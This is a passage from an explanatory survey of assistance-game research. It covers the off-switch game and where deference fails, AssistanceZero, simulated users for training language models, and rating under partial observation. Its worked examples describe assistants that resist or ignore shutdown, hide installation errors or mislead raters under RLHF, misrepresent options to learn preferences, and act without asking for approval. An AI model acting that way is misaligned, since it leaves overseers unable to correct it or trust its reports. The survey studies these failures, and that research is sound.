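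As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. However, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who had been asked to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the model of a teaching person was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. In simulations with this mix of people, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's barely changed. But the pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

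A more accurate model of behaviour might not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse at inferring what they want. For instance, a model might predict very accurately how often people do things that make their goal obvious. That doesn't improve its inferences, which depend on how well it interprets ambiguous actions.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block example, someone who knows how the pragmatic assistant interprets her moves can always get the shape she wants. With the literal assistant, nobody can get the low shape if b is 0.2. This is an advantage, but only for people who discover how the assistant interprets them, and the block-building results come from simulated people. The example also allows no other communication,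 and if the person could say which shape she wanted, the literal assistant would not need to infer it from her move.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about θ can also give an assistant a reason to let people stop it. An agent with a fixed goal may resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an assistant that is unsure what a person wants would behave differently.

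The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the assistant off. Suppose Ana's assistant is about to buy a non-refundable ticket. It assigns probability 0.9 to the ticket being worth +10 to her and 0.1 to it being worth −10. Not buying is worth 0.

| The agent's choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
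|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 | 8 |
| Wait, if Ana never errs | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Wait, if Ana errs 20% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 | 7 |

If Ana never errs, waiting is worth 1 more than acting, and this difference is the value of the information in her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. For waiting to have this advantage, the assistant has to treat Ana's decision as evidence about her preferences. If it thought she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be no more useful than tossing a coin.

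If Ana is wrong 20% of the time, the agent does better to act at once. Let p be the probability that the purchase is good and e the probability that Ana makes the wrong decision. The expected value of waiting is 10(p − e) and that of acting is 10(2p − 1), so the agent should wait only if e is less than 1 − p, which means Ana is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. With p at 0.9, she has to be wrong less than 10% of the time.

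In practice, people are more likely to notice a terrible plan than a slightly bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by making the person's probability of allowing the action, π(U), depend on its utility U. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how sharply the person's approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her decisions depending on U, and it grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The second term is the loss overruling would cause if it were unrelated to U, as a power cut would be.

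### When deference fails

The same formula shows why the assistant stops deferring as it learns. If Ana's agent becomes 99% sure that the purchase is good, it should defer only if she errs less than 1% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a person who signals their preferences to the assistant. If the person is not fully rational, the assistant leaves its off switch working only when it is uncertain.

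This is sometimes the right result. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Designers can't guarantee deference simply by making an assistant more uncertain. In their simulations, an assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the assistant had more actions to choose from. In the game, the assistant can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, find out for itself, and then decide.

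The more serious problem is misplaced confidence. Suppose the purchase really has a 90% chance of being good and Ana errs 5% of the time. Waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 8, so the agent should wait. But if a mistake in its prior makes it 99% sure, it will act. If its prior rules out a bad purchase, nothing Ana does can change that belief, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

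*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in the reward function can have the same effect. In one example, an assistant chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus, and the assistant values the risky plan at either 2 or 54. It then chooses the risky plan whatever the person tells it. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the person's expected reward, while all the other cases together contribute at most 1.45.

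Adding an off switch does not help if the faulty assistant can ignore it. It values being off at 0, which is less than it expects from the risky plan. Carey considers several fixes:

- The designers could hard-code the assistant to obey a shutdown order. The person could then order the safe plan and switch off an assistant that disobeyed, for an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty assistant that can avoid situations where the switch works will do so.
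- They could give it a large reward for shutting down. It would then shut down even when it was working correctly, and be useless.
- They could make shutting down worth as much to it as continuing. A tiny cost of avoiding the switch would then be enough to make it accept shutdown, but a tiny benefit would be enough to make it avoid the switch.

Checking the assistant's model against what people do can catch some errors, but not all. Suppose Ana always orders refundable tickets, but the assistant's code doesn't distinguish them from non-refundable ones. The assistant would predict every order correctly and pass the check, but might then buy only non-refundable tickets.

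These failures matter because an off switch is most useful when something else has gone wrong. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises what Nate Soares and colleagues asked of a corrigible agent in 2015. It should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, and tend to repair safety measures that break. An agent in an assistance game does these things only if it expects them to serve the person's preferences, so its corrigibility depends on the accuracy of its beliefs.

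How an agent responds to an off switch can also depend on how people use the switch and on what the agent knows about them. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should. For example, the person must never request shutdown when it isn't needed, and the agent must know what the person has observed.

Carey suggests adding a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify. The module could override the agent even if the agent's prior or reward function was wrong, and the agent would need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks an assistance game could probably describe such a system, but does not present a design.

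## Can assistance games be solved for realistic tasks?

Only small or specially structured assistance games can be solved exactly. Approximate solutions work well enough to help people build houses in a video game. Researchers have also started to train language models in a similar way, and the results depend heavily on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

### What makes these games hard

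Fixing the person's behaviour turns the game into a POMDP, but the assistant still has to plan for every belief about θ it might form. If Ana has ten yes-or-no preferences, θ has 1,024 possible values and each belief is a list of 1,024 probabilities, so the planner can't list the beliefs and plan for each one separately.

The task grows if the planner must also optimise Ana's behaviour. A joint plan must include a rule for what she does under each value of θ, and with three possible actions there are about 10⁴⁸⁸ such rules for a single step. The method of Malik and colleagues cuts the computation exponentially, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that it is still too slow to run while an assistant is working with someone.

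The general case is harder still, because the person and the assistant may each see things the other doesn't. Emmons and colleagues point out that finding the best pair of policies is then NEXP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. In the worst cases, the running time must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the game. This has been proven for NEXP-hard problems but is still an open question for NP-hard ones.

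Many assistance games are much easier than the worst case, but no general-purpose solver can be both exact and fast. Researchers therefore have to hold the person's behaviour fixed, study only games with a convenient structure, or accept a suboptimal plan.

### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the person's behaviour and looked for a good approximate response. Their task uses Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The player sees a blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the player's actions. The reward parameter θ is the whole blueprint, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

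Their system, AssistanceZero, has a neural network that reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each location in the blueprint;
- the probability of each action the player might take next;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a probability for each of the assistant's own actions, which shows the planner where to look first.

The first output makes the huge number of blueprints manageable. The grid has 1,100 locations and ten block types, counting air, so the network has to output only 11,000 probabilities. If it gives a 70% chance that an empty location should hold a plank, placing one there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until it learned more.

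AssistanceZero chooses actions with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that the program AlphaZero used for chess and Go. A chess program can calculate the position after each move, but here the next state depends on the player and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. The search therefore uses the network's predictions:

1. It picks an assistant action that looks valuable or that it has seldom tried.
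2. It draws a player action from the predicted probabilities and works out the resulting state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprint.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet examined, and uses the network's estimate of future reward from there.
5. It uses the total to update the value of every action along the way.

After many such simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. During training, the assistant plays with a simulated player. The network then learns to predict the true blueprint, the player's actions and the rewards, and to imitate the search's choices. The improved network guides the next round of play.

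The table shows results with a simulated player, on houses that were not in the training data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 72% | 203 | 0.0% |
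| PPO without memory | 72% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO without memory, rewarded only for its own actions | 74% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 74% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27.0% |

An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. With the blueprint hidden, it had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time. The reward signal was very noisy, because the shared reward also depends on what the player does and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it mainly learned to stop building. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces the noise, but it could then gain reward by preventing the player from placing blocks and placing them itself.

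AssistanceZero avoids the problem by learning to predict the blueprint separately. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and had the trained network choose actions directly, it did just as well, so the search was useful mainly during training.

### Which simulated player to train with

An assistant trained with a simulated player may fail to help a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the player. Some chose actions to earn reward, and others imitated recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. A third kind, called piKL, combined imitation with tree search, so that it acted like the recorded people but made fewer mistakes.

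| Player, building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| Real people | 80% |
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 99% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 100% |
| Imitation | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 75% |

The reward-seeking models built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly, although one was close to the Boltzmann-rational model that much of inverse planning relies on. These models also produced the worst assistants when Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with every simulated player. The imitation models predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Combining imitation with search produced the best assistants overall.

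Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people try an assistant trained this way. Each person built the same house once for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, people gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For instance, when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

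This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a long task with a complicated goal. But AssistanceZero solves only the POMDP that results from fixing the player's behaviour. It doesn't work out how a player should teach the assistant, and it isn't guaranteed to come close to the best joint plan.

### How much an efficient algorithm can guarantee

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide a guarantee for a game of many short rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant also sees the reward, which the original assistance game doesn't allow. The person and the assistant have to learn to work together without a common controller.

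They measure success by assistance regret. After T rounds, this is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned),

where the best pair is chosen with hindsight and α is the share of its reward that the players aim for. If regret grows more slowly than T, the players earn at least that share on average in the long run. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

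A small example shows where this number comes from. On each trip, Ana has one of six needs, all equally common. Before the trip, she presses one of two buttons, and her agent then books one of three hotels. The reward is 1 if the hotel meets her need.

| Ana's need | Central hotel | Airport hotel | Guest house | Best signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late check-in | 1 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Early breakfast | 1 | 1 | 0 | Left |
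| Airport shuttle | 0 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Quiet room | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Desk | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |

Ana can assign buttons to her six needs in 64 ways, and the agent can assign hotels to buttons in nine, which makes 576 joint policies. However, once the agent has settled on a hotel for each button, Ana's best policy is to press whichever button gets her a suitable hotel. The planner therefore only has to compare the nine hotel assignments. The best one is the airport hotel for the left button and the guest house for the right, which meets all six needs.

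With ten buttons and 100 hotels, there are too many combinations to check. A greedy planner picks the hotel that meets the most needs, then repeatedly adds the one that meets the most remaining needs. In the example, it starts with the central hotel and eventually meets five of the six needs. This works fairly well because of diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. The airport hotel meets three needs alone, but adds only one once the central hotel is available.

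Suppose there are k buttons. Adding all k hotels from the best plan to the current plan would close the gap in reward between the two, so adding at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it. After k greedy choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap remains. This fraction rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as k grows, so the greedy plan achieves at least 63% of the best possible reward.

This simple argument fails if Ana's signals also affect the reward directly, for example because she signals by booking the flight. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore optimise a smoother version of the problem, in which the assistant can mix responses. They then convert the mixture back into definite responses and keep the 63% guarantee.

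They also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve efficiently, and most complexity theorists believe it is smaller than NP. The proof starts from the maximum coverage problem, which asks which k sets from a collection cover the most elements. The hotel example has this form, with hotels as sets and needs as elements. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. This limit applies to the hardest cases, and an algorithm may do much better on ordinary ones, as the greedy planner does here.

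Ana and her agent also have to agree on what each button means. In the proposed solution, the person works out a joint plan and changes it as rarely as possible, while the assistant separately learns which response earns the most reward after each signal. Regret, the total shortfall over T rounds, then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code for announcing new plans, regret grows roughly as the square root of T, and halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

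The guarantee requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do. It also assumes that earlier rounds don't influence later preferences. In a game with three preferences and two signals, an adversary who chose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds could limit the players to a reward of one half per round, although some fixed pair of policies would have earned at least two thirds. Each round is a single exchange, so the result doesn't cover long tasks with one goal, such as building a house.

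### Training language models this way

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to turn a conversation into an assistance game. The messages are the actions, and θ is a written description of what the user wants. One language model plays the user, and another judges whether the assistant has completed the task. Both see the description. As in other assistance games, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions and would gain less from fooling the user.

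AssistanceZero's planning method is harder to transfer to conversations. In Minecraft, the network can predict a blueprint one location at a time, and a program can score every block exactly. A user's wishes have no fixed list of parts to predict, and a judge model can only estimate how well a conversation went.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a training method very close to this sketch. They trained a small language model with reinforcement learning in conversations of up to five turns. The simulated user and the judges knew the user's intent, but the assistant didn't. They varied only the simulated user between versions. Some versions used an ordinary language model told to play a user, while another used a model fine-tuned on messages that real users had written to chatbots.

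The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one. The benchmark has 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist. The last column comes from a study in which 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks.

| Simulated user in training | Wins on the benchmark | Wins with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55% | 51% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 60% | not tested |
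| Role-playing model with varied personas | 61% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68% | 58% |

Training an assistant with the basic role-playing model brought no measurable benefit when it talked to real people. Testing it with the same simulator didn't reveal this problem, because it scored 88.5 out of 100, almost the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When both talked to the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Larger fine-tuned simulators produced significantly better assistants, but larger role-playing models didn't.

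Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative. A model playing Ana might state her budget, deadline and dislike of late arrivals in one message, whereas Ana might write only "Lyon on Tuesday, not too early". *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) warns that such simulators also make assistants look better in tests than they are. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses part of the problem by withholding parts of a complete request during training. It varies how much is missing and how many exchanges the assistant may use, then evaluates the trained assistants with users.

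Other researchers apply assistance games to language models without training the models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a model propose several possible intents, then apply the value-of-information rule, counting what the model could learn from a user's corrections as well as from answers. In simulated cooking tasks, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When simulated users could correct its answers to factual questions, it relied more on corrections and asked less. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt like this, and they generally sought less clarification when given more time to think. The method hasn't yet been tested with real users.

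Generating the right candidate goals may be harder than choosing among them. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the set of possible goals grow and shrink during a conversation, and have a language model compare the candidates in pairs. On 30 multiple-choice questions, this method always found the right answer when the candidates included it, while asking the model directly gave the right answer 56–63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the method was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the simpler alternatives.

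An assistant can also help without inferring a specific goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains coding assistants to increase the user's influence over what happens next, for example by writing routine code and leaving decisions to the user. Programmers preferred the resulting assistant to a baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

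## What goes wrong when people or assistants see only part of the situation?

Ana's agent may not know what she wants, and Ana may not know what her agent has seen or done. The assistance games described so far include only the first gap, because θ is the only thing hidden from either player. In practice, an agent might read forty web pages and show Ana a three-line summary. She can react only to what she sees, so the summary affects what the agent can learn about her preferences.

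### Ratings based on part of the picture

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a version in which raters compare examples of an agent's behaviour. The standard method assumes that raters see everything. Suppose instead that a rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of events s. The comparisons then reveal the return the rater expects after seeing the log, not the true return G(s):

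G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′), where o is the log that s produces and the sum runs over all sequences s′.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, training with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest average G_obs, which measures how good the policy's behaviour looks to the rater.

In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. Success is worth another 10, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts a further 1 because the rater dislikes it. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure.

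The table compares an easy installation with a hard one. The easy one succeeds 50% of the time, and the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. The hard one succeeds 10% of the time, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

| Next step | Easy: true value | Easy: apparent value | Hard: true value | Hard: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
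| Install and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the easy installation, the agent learns during training to hide errors. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater sees a silent log and values it at −2, an overestimate of 3. This happens half the time, so the average overestimate is 1.5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's policy makes the rater overestimate more than a reference policy does and also looks better to the rater.

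With the hard installation, the agent should stop, but stopping looks suspicious to the rater. The agent learns in training to attempt an installation that fails nine times in ten, because the log then shows that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification. The rater underestimates the return by less than under the reference policy, but the true return is lower.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, if the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal and the optimal policy doesn't look best, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Making raters more suspicious does not always help. With the easy installation, logging errors looks best once the rater's suspicion exceeds 83%, but with the hard one, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best.

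### When modelling the rater helps

One possible fix is to treat a rating as a judgment of what the rater believes happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designers had known that these evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could have used their approval as evidence that grasping was good.

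Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs may leave some ambiguity, but in a second example from Lang and colleagues, knowing those beliefs lets an agent correct for them. The agent installs NumPy, a Python package. Success is worth 5 and normally leaves no message, so it looks the same as not trying. If the rater thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success, ordinary training teaches the agent to produce a long log that the rater doesn't want to read. An agent that knows about the 10% can instead work out the value of stopping from other logs, and learn from the ratings that a silent log looks worth 0.5 more than stopping. Since 0.5 is 10% of 5, it can infer that success is worth 5 more than stopping.

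The same correction fails for the CUDA installation. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned error messages off, so the ratings determine only a weighted average of the values of success in the two cases. A reward function could fit every rating while giving a large bonus for success with error messages off and an offsetting penalty for success with them on. An agent trained on it would learn to hide errors.

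Lang and colleagues tested modelling the rater's beliefs, using a simulated rater in four cases where ordinary training produced the wrong policy. Modelling them produced the optimal policy in three cases, but one of those successes was luck, because the ratings had left the answer ambiguous. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

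Because real raters don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", each with a number for how strongly the rater thinks it is present. The rating is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the feature's value to the rater. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary in enough different ways. But if every hotel description that makes Ana think a room is quiet also makes her think it equally clean, her ratings reveal only the combined value of quiet and cleanliness.

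Designers don't know people's exact features either. Lang and Forré prove that a different set of features can replace them if it can express every return function and feedback pattern that the true set allows, and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but do not test this.

### Do language models learn to mislead raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to check each answer, or ten to check each program.

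| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved, so Wen and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more convincing but not better at the task. The time limits matter, because people with more time to check might have caught more errors.

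Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They suggest these bugs may explain much of the result. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim.

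The theorem about partial views does not depend on this experiment. It describes which policy looks best with unlimited feedback, not how close a particular training run will come to that policy.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant would ever withhold information from a person if it shared that person's true reward instead of learning to earn good ratings. In their model, the partially observable assistance game, the person and the assistant each receive their own observations. The function O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ) gives the probability that the person observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ after they take actions aᴴ and aᴬ and the state becomes s′.

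An action is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but would give the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could reproduce the second from the first by discarding details or adding noise, but could not do the reverse. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, even though interference leaves her less certain.

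Having the same reward as the person often makes an assistant more open. Suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

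But sometimes the best assistant interferes. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Six are available, but only two work with her other software. The assistant knows which two, and can influence her choice only by removing versions from the list. Removing the other four raises her chance of picking a version that works from one in three to 100%.

This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send the person everything it knows in a message. Emmons and colleagues add that messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so the incentive may persist even when an assistant can send text.

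### Why less information can tell a person more

The shortened list seems to contradict the standard theorem that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. She can always ignore it, so a longer list should never be worse than a shorter one.

The assistant's choice of what to remove is itself informative. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions will work. She can't learn that from the full list, so the full list doesn't give her all the information that the short one does. If she knew only that some versions were missing, she would learn less from the short list than from the full one.

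Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects but give the person strictly more information, assuming she knows which policy the assistant follows. Removing the incompatible versions is interference under the definition for actions but not under the one for policies.

Every game of this kind provably has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. This extends the standard theorem for a single decision-maker to two players with a shared reward, and the main idea is the same. If a more informative policy exists, the assistant can switch to it, and the person can discard the extra information and act as before. However, the result assumes that the person responds optimally to the assistant's policy, and real people may not.

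### Interfering to learn preferences or simplify a choice

If the person doesn't respond optimally, an assistant may interfere to find out what she wants. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about who made the processor. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types on her behalf, but both available machines have ordinary processors, so her choice reveals only which maker she prefers. The assistant can learn which type she prefers by making one of the machines appear to have graphics processors.

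Suppose the right maker is worth 0.1 to her now, the right type is worth 1 later, and the assistant initially considers both types equally likely to be her favourite. If it shows her the real options, she gets 0.1 now and an average of 0.5 later. If it misrepresents them, she gets the right maker only half the time, for an average of 0.05 now, but the assistant always picks the right type later, which is worth 1. Her average total rises from 0.6 to 1.05.

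The assistant could avoid this if the person told it which type she preferred. If she couldn't tell it directly, she could still use her choice as a code, for example by picking the first machine to mean "graphics processors". Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible, because she would have to ignore her preference between the machines, and she and the assistant would both have to know the code.

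An assistant may also interfere to make a decision easier. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the better setting and how much better it is, while a short summary leaves out the size of the difference. With only the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she chooses correctly 98% of the time with the summary. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant does better by withholding the manual. This incentive exists even if neither player has private information, but it disappears if the person always chooses the better option.

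The result depends heavily on how error-prone she is. If β is 0.1, the manual is better than the summary, at 2.60 against 2.39, because it helps her most when the stakes are high. An assistant with the wrong model of a person's mistakes could therefore withhold information she would have used well. The calculation also leaves out the effort of reading a long manual, which may be a more realistic reason to prefer a summary.

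### How much should an assistant hide?

An assistant can pass on what it knows by hiding options, but this can also remove options the person has good reason to want. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with five products. Each has two features with random values between 0 and 1, and its utility is their sum. The person sees one feature of every product, and the assistant sees the other feature of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, choosing those with the lowest values of its own feature and counting any value it can't see as 0.5. The person then chooses from the rest using only the feature she sees.

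The table gives the exact average utility for two extreme kinds of person when the assistant sees its feature for two products.

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the highest value she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | **1.35** |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | **1.21** | 1.21 |

If the person chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. If she chooses carefully, it should hide only one, because hiding more wastes what she knows. Simulations with β from 0.01 to 100 showed the same pattern. They also showed that an assistant with no private information should hide nothing, and that it should hide more as it knows more. Emmons and colleagues did not test this with real people.

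### When an assistant stops asking for approval

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person knows everything relevant, and an assistant never does better by bypassing them if they are perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player separate information and keeps the other rules.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is for the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

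| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't infer from the request which code it has. On the old system, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On the new system, running it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would be 2.

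Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. However, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In one example, there are three system versions and two kinds of code. If the person sees only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant always asks before running code. If she sees the whole number, it asks about one kind of code and runs the other without asking. The extra information helps her make better decisions about the first kind, but the rule she uses to approve those requests would lead to worse decisions about the second.

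More communication can have the same effect. Suppose Ana's agent has found a morning, afternoon or evening ticket. Ana knows whether she has to travel in the morning, afternoon or evening, or can travel at any time. All 12 combinations of ticket and travel need are equally likely. She gains 6 from a ticket she can use and loses 10 from one she can't, or only 4 if it is for the evening, because evening tickets are partly refundable. The agent can book at once or ask her to approve "a ticket", and it may be able to attach a message.

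| Messages available | Best plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always ask | 1.50 |
| Two | Ask about morning and afternoon tickets, and book evening ones at once | 2.33 |
| Three | Always ask | 3.00 |

Without messages, Ana approves only if she can travel at any time. With two messages, the agent can tell her whether a ticket is for the morning or the afternoon, where mistakes are most harmful. If it also asked about evening tickets, two kinds of ticket would have to share a message and the average payoff would be 2.17, so it books evening tickets without asking. With three messages, it can describe every ticket and has no reason to book without asking her. Garber and colleagues show that adding a single message can make an assistant that always asked almost stop asking.

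In these games, the person is better off, by the measure both players use, when the assistant asks less. Garber and colleagues warn that this measure may omit some of what she cares about, in which case an assistant that bypasses her to maximise it could do harm. Their model also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the players interact only once. Within those limits, a designer who wants an assistant to keep asking should let it describe each proposed action fully, because a partial description can give it a reason to act without asking.

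## What should a planner do when preferences change?

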